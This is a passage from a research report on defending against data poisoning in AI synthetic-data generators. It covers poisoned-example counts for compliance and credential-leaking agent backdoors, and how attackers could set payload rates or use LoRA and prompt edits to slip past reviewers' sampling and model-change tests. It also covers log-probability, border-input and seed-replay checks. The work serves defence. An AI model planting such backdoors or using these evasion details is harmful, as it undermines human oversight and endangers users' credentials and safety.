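Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviors: writing gibberish, changing language and complying with requests. They leave open whether a more complex behavior, such as taking harmful actions only in particular situations, would need more data.

They also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a finished product. Some of their results suggest it may not. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They then fine-tuned poisoned models on questions in German with answers in English, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and in Pythia similar training brought it almost to zero.

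This may favor the defender more than a real case would. The corrective examples directly targeted the unwanted behavior, which was answering in German, and a developer who doesn't know a backdoor exists can't choose examples to counter it. Real safety training covers some likely targets, such as harmful requests, but it might not affect a backdoor that inserts a flaw into code. Souly and colleagues cite earlier research with mixed results, including some studies in which backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models.

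How large k should be depends on whether backdoors persist through later training. If later training removes weak backdoors, an attacker presumably has to plant more payloads to leave a strong one, and reviewers can inspect a smaller share. k should be smallest for data used near the end of training, when little else follows. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that when all the poisoned examples came at the beginning of a single round of fine-tuning, the clean examples after them eventually removed the backdoor. Developers usually shuffle a run before training on it, which removes this protection because some payloads will come late.

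### How the count varies between backdoors

Two later studies measured the number of poisoned examples for other behaviors, and their answers differ by a factor of about 20.

The lower count comes from Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They studied a compliance backdoor, which leads a model to agree to requests it would otherwise refuse. The poisoned answers in the training data contained nothing harmful. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, 5 to 250 of them poisoned. They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests that it had refused before fine-tuning, and had another model judge whether the answers were harmful.

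The effect leveled off at about 50 poisoned examples for both model sizes and all dataset sizes. Above that number, the models almost always agreed when the trigger was present. In the 1-billion-parameter model, about 80% of the answers with the trigger were harmful, compared with less than 15% without it.

Fifty poisoned examples don't guarantee harm, however. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to agree after about the same number but stopped writing after that, so it produced almost no harmful answers. Tan and colleagues also tried training data with no harmful requests. The models then needed about 150 poisoned examples to respond reliably to the trigger, and the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers only about 20% of the time.

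Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) report the higher count in *SilentCall*. Their backdoor affects agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the trigger is present, the agent performs the requested task but also runs a command that sends the user's passwords or other credentials to an outsider. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model ran the malicious command on at least 90% of the requests with the trigger.

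No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when 750 would have been almost half of the dataset. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The percentage of poisoned data was a poor predictor of success. When 25% to 35% of the data was poisoned, 22 of 48 runs succeeded, but when 35% to 45% was poisoned, only 6 of 17 did.

Chance also had a large effect. Four runs that used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, and differed only in their random seed, had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. The last two count as failures, but even an agent that leaks credentials on 23.1% of triggered requests is unsafe. Reviewers who take 750 as the smallest dangerous number are therefore relying on a strict definition of success. But an attacker who wants to be confident of the result would have to plant well over 1,000 payloads, which would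 be easier to find.

The evidence for a constant count is also weaker here than for the simpler backdoors. The largest dataset had about 6,400 examples, so 750 poisoned examples were always at least 19% of the total. In a run of one million they would be 0.075%, a share about 250 times smaller (own calculation). Pallakonda and colleagues tested only one model size and one attack in these runs.

The table converts the counts into shares, using the finite-run formula from the previous section (own calculations).

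| Payload count, k | Where the count comes from | Share to inspect for 95% | Same, if reviewers recognize half the payloads | Chance of a catch with a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Compliance backdoor, Tan and colleagues | 5.8% | 11.6% | 39% |
| 90 | Switch to German in fine-tuning (upper end), Souly and colleagues | 3.3% | 6.5% | 60% |
| 250 | Gibberish in pretraining, Souly and colleagues | 1.2% | 2.4% | 92% |
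| 750 | Tool-call backdoor, lowest count that worked, Pallakonda and colleagues | 0.4% | 0.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Tool-call backdoor, success common, Pallakonda and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.6% | over 99.9% |

Complicated behaviors may need more poisoned examples than simple ones, but these experiments can't establish that, because they also used different models, learning rates and definitions of success. They differed in training passes too: Pallakonda and colleagues went through their data twice, while Tan and colleagues went through theirs once. If a model learns the backdoor through repeated exposure, a developer who trains for several passes over a run lowers the number of payloads an attacker needs.

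Supporters of a fixed share thus have good evidence that some share is right, but much weaker evidence about which one. A 1% share is ample for the tool-call backdoor and nearly adequate for 250 payloads, but it would miss a compliance backdoor of 50 payloads more than half the time. A reviewer who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect has to plan for the smallest credible count. That is currently about 50 payloads, which means reading almost 6% of the run.

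### Evidence that percentages matter

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may not be constant for every kind of poisoning. Phantom Transfer, a 2026 study of a subtler kind, found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned data. If so, a sample of fixed size remains as likely to include poisoned outputs as runs grow, although reviewers may find subtle payloads harder to recognize.

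Pallakonda and colleagues found that the percentage of poisoned examples also affected how well the tool-call backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor ran the malicious command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models did so. This sets an upper limit on the share an attacker would want to poison, but the limit does not help reviewers of a large run, where the poisoned share can be far smaller. In the running example, clean outputs outnumber payloads by about 4,000 to one.

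### How many payloads a poisoned generator writes

In the experiments so far, researchers put poisoned examples directly into the training data. Reviewers are concerned with the case where a generator writes those examples, and an attacker who has tampered with the generator's weights may not be able to make it write enough of them.

The figure of under 0.1% from Liang and colleagues is relevant here. Their generators were 8-billion-parameter Llama models fine-tuned on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. Many of the models misbehaved when a query contained the trigger or the poisoned subject, so the poisoning had often worked.

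Such queries were rare in all three collections that Liang and colleagues searched, which held more than 4.3 million queries in total. Besides the 0.09% result, three comparisons between a poisoned subject and a collection gave 0.23%, 0.24% and 0.00%. Liang and colleagues argue that an attacker gains nothing by poisoning the generator more heavily, because the queries limit how often the payload can appear.

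These percentages are less reassuring as counts. In a run of one million outputs, 0.1% would allow 1,000 payloads, twenty times the threshold of 50 for the compliance backdoor, and 0.24% would be 2,400. Only the comparison that gave 0.00% is reassuring at this scale, because a figure that rounds to 0.00% is below 0.005%, or fewer than 50 queries per million (own calculations).

The detailed results also vary more than the summary figure suggests. Liang and colleagues list 21 measurements for ordinary attacks, covering three goals for each of seven methods. Nine are above 0.1%. The highest is 1.10%, or 11,000 outputs in a run of one million, and the median is 0.05%, or 500 outputs. Six are zero, but by the rule of three, a zero from 5,000 answers, for example, would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.06%, or 600 outputs per million (own calculations).

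These counts probably overstate the danger in one respect, because an output that carries the payload isn't necessarily an effective poisoned example. To learn a backdoor, a model has to train on examples that contain both the trigger and the behavior, but ordinary queries almost never contain the trigger. A generator that occasionally insults its users without any trigger might make the new model occasionally rude, which ordinary testing could detect. This limitation doesn't apply when the payload is a false claim or a biased recommendation, because the new model can learn it from the text alone.

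In other respects, the counts may understate the rate of poisoned outputs, because the attacks behind these 21 measurements were not designed to spread through synthetic data. The 0.24% ceiling also doesn't apply to an insider who can edit prompt templates to make the poisoned subject or the trigger appear more often, or to someone who tampers with a filter to let payloads through.

### Whether the attacker can hold the count constant

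Measurements of poisoned generators support a more basic objection to the fixed share. Someone who poisons web pages creates a set number of documents, which doesn't grow when a developer collects more clean text. A poisoned generator instead produces payloads at a constant rate. If one output in 4,000 carries a payload, a run of one million will contain about 250 and a run of 100 million about 25,000 (own calculation). The sample of 12,000 therefore works equally well on both runs.

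On this view, the experiments show how few payloads an attacker needs, but not that a tampered generator would stop at that number. A fixed sample protects reviewers against an attacker who can't control the rate or doesn't know how long the run will be.

The reply is that a careful attacker would choose the rate to suit the size of the run. An insider is likely to know how many outputs the developer plans to generate. If the plan is for 100 million, the insider needs a rate of only one in 400,000 to obtain 250 payloads, and the sample of 12,000 would almost certainly contain none. Because the generator is random, an attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of at least 250 payloads would have to aim for an average of about 277, but this would only reduce the share that reviewers must inspect from 1.2% of the run to 1.1% (own calculation).

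How precisely an attacker can control the rate of poisoned outputs probably depends on which part of the generator they change. If they change a template or a filter, they could set the rate by choosing which inputs the change affects. Controlling the rate through the weights is likely to be harder, because measured rates vary widely between attacks. The evidence doesn't show whether anyone could reliably train a generator to write a payload once in 400,000 outputs.

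The fixed share therefore protects against a more capable attacker than the fixed sample does, but it requires reviewers to know the length of the run. If they sample before approval, they must base the sample size on the longest run the approval allows. For 250 payloads in a run of up to 100 million outputs, that means about 1.2 million test outputs (own calculation). If the developer later extends the run past the approved length, an attacker can insert the same number of payloads at a lower rate, so the original sample is too small.

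## The view that a small statistical comparison is enough

The sample sizes calculated so far are large because reviewers have to draw at least one poisoned output. Those calculations assume that tampering doesn't change how the generator writes its clean outputs. Supporters of a small statistical comparison can reject that assumption, at least for tampering with a model's weights.

A language model uses the same weights for every text it writes. Someone who fine-tunes it to plant payloads in texts about one subject changes most of those weights, which slightly changes how likely the model is to pick each word in every other text. Reviewers could then detect the tampering from a few hundred unpoisoned outputs, and the payload rate would hardly matter. The minimum of 11,800 outputs for any test wouldn't apply either, because its proof also assumes that the clean outputs stay the same.

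### How the comparison works

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed the method for customers of commercial model services. A provider might quantize a model (store its weights with less precision) to save money, or watermark its text by slightly favoring certain words.

For each prompt, the customer collects several answers from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model. A two-sample test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the two sets.

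To measure the difference, the test needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues recommend the Hamming kernel, which lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, combines these scores:

MMD = average score within the old set + average score within the new set − 2 × average score between the sets.

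If both sets come from the same source, answers match across the sets as often as they do within each set, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose all answers are one token long. The old generator answers "yes" 50% of the time and the new one 60%, and both otherwise answer "no". Two old answers match 50% of the time, two new ones 52%, and an old and a new one 50%. The MMD is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. This equals the sum of the squared differences in the "yes" and "no" shares, 0.1² + 0.1² (own calculation). Gao and colleagues use the name MMD for this squared distance, while statisticians often use it for the square root.

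Chance also produces small differences, so the reviewer needs to know how large an MMD to expect from two identical generators. A permutation test can estimate this. The reviewer pools the two sets, splits the answers at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating the process many times. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test flags a difference at the 5% level. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues instead ran a repeated A/A comparison, drawing 1,000 pairs of sets from the unchanged model.

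The Hamming kernel misses some changes because it records only how often each token appears at each position. If an old generator wrote "hot day" and "cold night" equally often, and a new one wrote "hot night" and "cold day" equally often, the MMD would be zero. Other kernels can detect any difference given enough text, but they do worse with small samples. For example, a kernel that counts only exact matches between whole answers helps little when no two answers in the sample are identical.

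### What the tests can detect

Gao and colleagues gave each model 25 short Wikipedia extracts to continue and collected an average of 10 answers per extract. They compared the first 50 tokens of each answer. With these 250 answers per model, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantization and watermarking at a 5% significance level.

The test's power varied widely between models. It detected 8-bit quantization every time in Llama-3 70B, but only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 6% in Gemma-2 9B. The last two figures are barely above the false alarm rate.

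The fine-tuning experiment is the best evidence for a footprint. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the data (42 weight updates), the test detected the change more than 50% of the time, even though the training was unrelated to the prompts. At the payload rate of the running example, a sample of 250 outputs would contain a payload only about 6% of the time (own calculation), so a test of this size depends almost entirely on the footprint.

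They also tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Later methods need much less text. A model calculates a probability for every possible token before choosing one, and some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compare these log-probabilities instead of the words. They send the prompt "x", request a single token, and record the log-probabilities, repeating this ten times for each side of the comparison. They then average each token's log-probability on each side, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average those differences over all the tokens. A permutation test determines whether the result is larger than chance would explain.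 Repetition is necessary because the log-probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because a server processes several customers' requests together.

One comparison tested the methods on 290 altered versions of five open models, some with very slight changes. It scored each method by its AUC, the chance that the method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and the older test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.670. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of one in every 1,024 weights, while the older test needed half the weights to be removed.

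Many services don't report log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from the output tokens alone by using border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely reply. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but when two are tied, tiny numerical fluctuations decide between them, so the reply varies between requests. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same reply every time. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal for the best possible test grows without limit if there is a tie and vanishes if there isn't.

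They find border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one distinct reply. They store 50 replies to each of five border inputs and later collect three new ones for each. Their test statistic is the total variation distance between the stored and new replies, averaged over the five prompts. For each prompt, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each reply's share of the two sets.

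| | Model equality testing | Log-probability tracking | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies per check | 250 from each model | 10 from each model | 15 new, 250 stored |
| Tokens compared per reply | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| AUC on slightly altered models | 0.670 | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Least fine-tuning detected in the method's own paper | 42 steps | 1 step | 1 step (AUC 0.87) |
| Yearly cost of hourly queries | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |

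The AUC for border inputs comes from a larger set of models, so it isn't exactly comparable with the other two. The first two costs appear to cover one reply per prompt each hour, while the third covers all 15 new replies. Collecting all ten replies every hour would raise the cost of log-probability tracking to about $1.40 a year (own calculation). All three costs are for a customer paying commercial prices.

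### When only a fraction of the outputs change

In these experiments, the change affected the model that wrote every output. The sample sizes don't carry over to a change that affects only a fraction p of the outputs and leaves the rest exactly as they were. In that case, if there is no declared change,

P_new = (1 − p) × P_old + p × P_payload.

The average of any feature of the outputs then moves by p times the difference between payloads and old outputs. Since the MMD is a squared distance, it shrinks by p²:

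MMD(old, new) = p² × MMD(old, payload).

The noise comes from ordinary variation among clean outputs, so it doesn't shrink with p. The random error in an average falls as 1/√n, so the error in a squared distance between two similar generators falls as 1/n. The signal is detectable only if p² is at least comparable to 1/n, so the required sample grows as 1/p². In the running example, p is one in 4,000, so 1/p² is 4,000², or 16 million (own calculation).

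The sample sizes in the table were calculated for this report by applying this factor to the 250 outputs that Gao and colleagues used. They are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and they are based on the assumption that the affected outputs differ from normal ones about as much as a quantized or watermarked model's outputs do.

| Share of outputs affected | Factor, 1/p² | Outputs needed from each generator |
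|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | hundreds |
| 16% | 39 | about ten thousand |
| 1% | 10,000 | millions |
| 0.1% | 1 million | hundreds of millions |
| 0.025% (running example) | 16 million | billions |

The 16% row corresponds to a real incident. Chauvin and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and that the company took weeks to discover them. Finding a change that affects one output in a thousand would take about 25,000 times as much text as finding one that affects 16% (own calculation), and the payloads in the running example are even rarer.

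In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a partial change by taking large collections of reviews, news stories and tweets written by one OpenAI model and replacing some of the texts with those of its successor. They compared collections using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions of a single feature, such as word count or emotional tone.

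Word count was the most sensitive feature. With 22,000 texts in each collection, it detected a 2% difference in the mixture 84% of the time, but never a 1% difference. With 11,000 texts, it detected a 3% difference 97% of the time, but never a 2% difference. This roughly fits the 1/p² rule, under which halving the sample should raise the smallest detectable share by a factor of about 1.4 (own calculation).

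A share of 0.025% is 80 times smaller than 2%, so detecting it would take 6,400 times as many texts as the 2% result required, or on the order of 100 million from each generator (own calculation). This estimate is lower than the one based on the MMD because the two OpenAI models wrote texts of noticeably different lengths. Payloads might not differ so clearly from clean outputs. Even so, the estimate is about 100 times the number of outputs in the running example, so reviewers could compare every output and still miss the payloads.

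An attacker's choice of payload could unintentionally make poisoning easier or harder for the test to detect. A payload that replaces a whole output with gibberish would have a large MMD from clean text. A programming tutorial with one unsafe line would otherwise resemble ordinary tutorials, and if that line came after the first 50 tokens, the test as Gao and colleagues ran it would not include it.

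The 1/p² rule applies to features that clean outputs also have. Suppose every payload contained a phrase that appears in 11.5% of clean outputs. Reviewers would need about 3 million outputs from each generator just to reduce the noise to the size of the shift that 250 payloads could cause. If no clean output contained the phrase, a sample of 12,000 would include three payloads on average, and even one would stand out (own calculations). The required sample then grows only as 1/p, provided reviewers know which phrase to count. Searching through many phrases would add some noise, because a few would differ between the samples by chance.

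### Which changes leave a footprint

The case for a small comparison therefore depends on whether tampering disturbs the clean outputs. Full fine-tuning appears to disturb them. The code experiment by Gao and colleagues supports this, as does the success of log-probability tracking with the prompt "x", which is unrelated to the training data. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned generators on thousands of examples, presumably far more training than the single step that the newer methods can detect.

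However, none of these detection studies tested a backdoored generator. Their altered models had undergone ordinary fine-tuning, quantization or random damage. Training a backdoor seems likely to change a model's outputs in a similar way, but the studies don't establish this, and they didn't test an attacker who was trying to keep the unpoisoned outputs unchanged.

Detection also depends on the method of fine-tuning. Many developers use LoRA, which trains a small set of added values instead of adjusting all the weights separately. Every detection method Chauvin and colleagues tested had difficulty with LoRA fine-tuning. In their measurements on a small Qwen model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one step of full fine-tuning (own calculation from their figures). After 256 steps, LoRA had moved them about as far as a single full step. If that distance is a reasonable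 guide to the footprint, as they suggest, a few hundred LoRA steps might be detectable. Their learning rate was very low, and a higher one would move the weights further.

An edit to a prompt can also affect many outputs if the model reads the added text every time it writes. Dima and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B for 3,000 fictional book reviews, then added a sentence to its instructions and generated 3,000 more. The sentence described the model as extremely dark and sad, but also told it to ignore this description. They repeated the experiment with a sentence describing the model as bright and happy. The individual reviews looked normal, but in both cases a test of their emotional tone detected the change with very high confidence.

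This suggests that an instruction about one rare subject might slightly alter outputs on other subjects if it appears in every prompt. If the instruction appears in only a few prompts, the outputs from the other prompts stay exactly the same. A post-processing step that edits a few finished texts also leaves the others unchanged. In both of these cases the mixture formula is exact, and a larger sample of clean outputs provides no further evidence.

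Tests that query the model directly may miss a prompt edit. If reviewers send "x" to the model without the generator's usual template, they are testing only the weights and the software that runs them. To test the template and post-processing too, they have to send inputs through the whole generator and examine the final output.

Statistical tests are therefore more useful for changes to the weights, which reviewers can't read, than for changes to templates and short programs, which they can read. Reading helps only if reviewers receive everything that affects the outputs, including any code that runs after the model.

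### Declared and undeclared changes

Even tampering that has a large effect on a generator's outputs is hard to distinguish from a declared change, because the declared change has a large effect too. When Gao and colleagues swapped one model for another, their test detected every swap with near-certainty, except between some Llama models. It also detected a change of temperature from 1 to 0.5 every time.

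An alarm doesn't show what caused the difference. Chauvin and colleagues state that log-probability tracking can't distinguish a new model from a change in the hardware or software that runs it. The direction of a difference can also mislead. In the book-review experiment, both added sentences made the reviews more negative on average, including the one about being bright and happy, so someone who saw only the scores would probably have guessed wrong about that sentence.

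Sometimes reviewers can separate the declared change from the rest. If a developer declares a new template, reviewers can put that template into a trusted copy of the old generator and compare its outputs with those of the submitted version. The trusted copy supplies the clean sample of P_declared that an ordinary A/B comparison lacks. Both generators should now behave identically, so an alarm would point to an undeclared change elsewhere, for example in the weights. The comparison wouldn't reveal a malicious instruction inside the template, because both generators would contain it. (Advocates of replay go further and match the random seeds, so that they can compare individual outputs.)

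The approach is harder to apply when the declared change is to the weights. Reviewers could repeat the fine-tuning themselves, but two training runs seldom produce identical weights, even without tampering. A test sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning might well detect the difference between two such runs too.

These tests work much better when the generator is supposed to stay the same, as it is between its approval and the end of the run. Reviewers could store some replies from the approved version and compare them with new ones collected regularly during the run. Unapproved edits happen in deployed systems. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on X ran with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

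A developer who controls the files can check the weights and templates more simply by comparing their cryptographic hashes with those of the approved version. Hashes don't help when another company hosts the generator and doesn't share its files, and they don't cover changes to software or hardware outside the approved files. Statistical tests can detect changes in both cases if the changes affect enough of the outputs.

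Frequent testing requires a stricter threshold than a single approval test. At a 5% significance level, hourly tests would produce about 440 false alarms a year (own calculation). Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. They counted a change only if the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms, and they found 37 suspected changes. The providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes either didn't reply or declined to give details, although one, Nebius AI, said it changed its systems regularly.

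The border-input study had slightly better confirmation. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A developer using that endpoint to write synthetic data would have been running a generator nobody had reviewed.

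## The view that outputs should be replayed

Statistical comparisons treat a generator's randomness as noise, and a payload in one output out of 4,000 is hard to distinguish from that noise. Advocates of replay would remove most of the noise by having the developer record the random seeds. Reviewers could then check whether the approved generator would have written each exact text, without needing a large sample to average out ordinary variation.

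Programmers debug software by recording every input that varies by chance and rerunning the program with those inputs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this method to language models that carry out tasks. It reports that a model running locally on one request at a time, with a fixed seed, produces exactly the same output each time. Models on commercial services don't, even when the developer turns off random sampling.

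### Two sources of difference

Two outputs from the same prompt can differ because the generator picks some of its words at random. Reusing the same seed reproduces those picks, but the outputs can still differ because the computer's arithmetic varies slightly between runs.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change a result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds long lists of numbers for every token, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits each list among its cores. To save time, servers also process several requests together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split the work differently for different batch sizes. The last digits of a result therefore depend on how many other requests the server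 was handling.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identified varying batch sizes as the main reason that identical requests get different answers. The lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

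Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how such differences spread. They generated answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again with varying batch sizes. The two versions usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most diverged almost immediately, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A reviewer who simply regenerated outputs and compared the texts would therefore find many mismatches even in a clean run. To avoid this, developers can make the arithmetic repeatable, or reviewers can use a comparison that tolerates rounding differences.

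### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. On one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved one.

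Common serving software now offers this option. *Vosti* (2026) notes that DeepSeek and two open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have brought such modes into production systems. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the mode a beta. It lists NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware and more than a dozen families of tested models, including Qwen3 and SmolLM2, the two models that wrote the math problems compared earlier. Its example uses temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed, so developers can have repeatable outputs without giving up random sampling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower.

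Later researchers tried to reduce this overhead. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, keep most of the ordinary kernels but pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so the kernels always split the work the same way. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch size and uses ordinary kernels. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text as usual, recheck a short stretch of tokens at a time in a fixed-size batch, and go back whenever a token doesn't match.

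The table converts the published measurements to a common scale (own calculations). The measurements come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they show a range of overheads but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the researchers measured | Time compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short texts | 2.1 times, later 1.6 times |
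| SGLang's repeatable mode, LMSYS | Average over several workloads | 1.3 times |
| SGLang's repeatable mode, Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests | 2.2 times |
| Batch-invariant kernels, Zhao and colleagues | Largest loss of throughput | 3.8 times |
| Fixed batch size, Zhao and colleagues | One generation step for 32 requests | 1.7 times |

Gond and colleagues designed their method for servers where only a few requests must be repeatable. A developer who wants reviewers to be able to replay any output in a run needs every request to be repeatable, so the method would probably save less there.

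Zhao and colleagues guarantee repeatability only when the hardware, kernel versions, number format and division of the model among GPUs all stay the same. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every result matched to the last digit in 10,000 runs on two separate machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Results from the older A100 differed slightly, so *EigenAI* recommends a separate group of checkers for each type of GPU. By the rule of three, 10,000 perfect matches still allow for up to 300 accidental mismatches in one million outputs (own calculation, treating the runs as independent), but reviewers could examine that many by hand.

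### Checking a finished text

Reviewers may not have the same hardware as the developer, which can cause small rounding differences when they replay outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces Token-DiFR, a method that tolerates these differences.

The method relies on the way most serving programs choose words. At each step, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. In Gumbel-max sampling, the program draws a random number for each token from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. It multiplies the number by the temperature, adds it to the logit, and picks the token with the highest total:

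total for token i = logit(i) + T × g(i).

Here T is the temperature and g(i) is the random number. Over many draws, this picks tokens with the same frequencies as ordinary random sampling. All the randomness is in the values of g, which anyone with the seed can recreate.

The reviewer feeds the original prompt and the finished output through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. The copy calculates the logits at every position from the tokens that actually came before it. This keeps an early mismatch from affecting the rest of the comparison, as it would if the reviewer regenerated the text. The pass is also about 3 to 5 times as fast as generating the text, because the GPU can process all the positions in parallel.

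At each position, the reviewer adds the recreated random numbers to the logits and finds the token with the highest total. The post-Gumbel logit difference is

difference = (highest total) − (total for the token in the output).

Suppose the temperature is 1, and the logits for "quick", "fast" and "purple" are 5.0, 4.2 and −3.0. If the random numbers added to them are 0.3, 1.4 and 0.5, the totals are 5.3, 5.6 and −2.5, so the output should contain "fast", which has the highest total. If it does, the difference between the expected token's total and the actual token's total is zero. If the output contains "quick" instead, the difference is 0.3, and if it contains "purple", the difference is 8.1. Rounding could explain a mismatch only when two totals are nearly equal, so a large difference is much more suspicious than a small one.

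Many generators are also set to exclude unlikely tokens. If the output contains a token that the trusted copy would have excluded, the difference is infinite, and Karvonen and colleagues replace it with a fixed maximum.

They tested Token-DiFR on three open models, with about a million output tokens for each setup. They report that more than 98% of tokens in honest outputs exactly matched those from the trusted copy, although one combination of model and software reached only about 95%. Matches alone are weak evidence because a model often has only one plausible next word. When they deliberately used the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched.

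The size of the differences is more informative. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, the method distinguished a 4-bit quantized version from the original with an AUC of 0.9993 after 300 tokens. The AUC was 0.977 when restricted to thresholds with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Both figures were 1.0000 by 1,000 tokens. The model equality test described earlier used 12,500 tokens from each model and still missed some quantized ones.

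Matching the seed helps because a replay then accepts only one text, with small variations, whereas a statistical comparison has to accept any text the generator might plausibly have written. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated this by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until its text was as predictable, on average, as the original's. A test based on average predictability then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR remained accurate.

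### Why averages hide a rare payload

These results concern faults that affect a model's entire output. Karvonen and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds or thousands of tokens to detect them. Averaging works when every output is slightly wrong, but it hides a payload that makes only one output very wrong.

Reviewers need a separate score for each output, because an average over the whole run would hide the payloads. If each of the 250 payloads in the running example replaces 20 tokens, and each replaced token has a difference of 10, the payloads raise the average difference by about 0.00014 across the run's 360 million tokens (360 per output). Changing the type of GPU would have a far larger effect, since honest outputs from Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 0.02 on A100 GPUs and close to zero on H200s. Within a single poisoned output, the 20 replaced tokens would raise the average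 by 0.56, which is easy to see (own calculations).

Karvonen and colleagues state that their check, usually run on batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, tests each batch as a whole and not the individual texts in it. Their default method also caps extreme differences so that a few outliers don't dominate the average, but those outliers may be the evidence that someone looking for payloads needs.

In an appendix to their paper, they simulated a bug closer to the problem of rare payloads. It made the program ignore the logits for 1% of tokens and choose at random among the most likely ones. When the choice was between the top two tokens, the average difference failed to separate the faulty Qwen3-30B-A3B outputs from honest ones produced on a mixture of hardware. When they set all but the largest 0.01% of differences to zero before averaging, the AUC rose to 1.0 with 10,000 tokens.

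This supports looking at the extremes, but the bug was much more common than a payload, affecting about 100 of the 10,000 tokens, spread over every text. In the running example, 10,000 tokens would be about 28 outputs, with a 0.7% chance of including at least one payload (own calculation). A better way of combining the scores can't help if the batch contains no payload.

A single output is also harder to judge than a large batch. If 1% of honest tokens differ because of rounding, an average output of 360 tokens contains three or four harmless mismatches, so reviewers can't flag every output that has a mismatch. They could instead flag any output that has a large difference. In the Llama 3.1 8B measurements, at least 10% of tokens chosen with the wrong seed had a difference above 2, compared with about 0.01% of honest tokens. If someone replaced 20 tokens with text that matched the trusted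 copy no better than text from the wrong seed, there would be about an 88% chance of at least one difference above 2. However, the trusted copy also excluded about 0.04% of honest tokens, so roughly one clean output in six would be flagged too (own calculations, treating tokens as independent).

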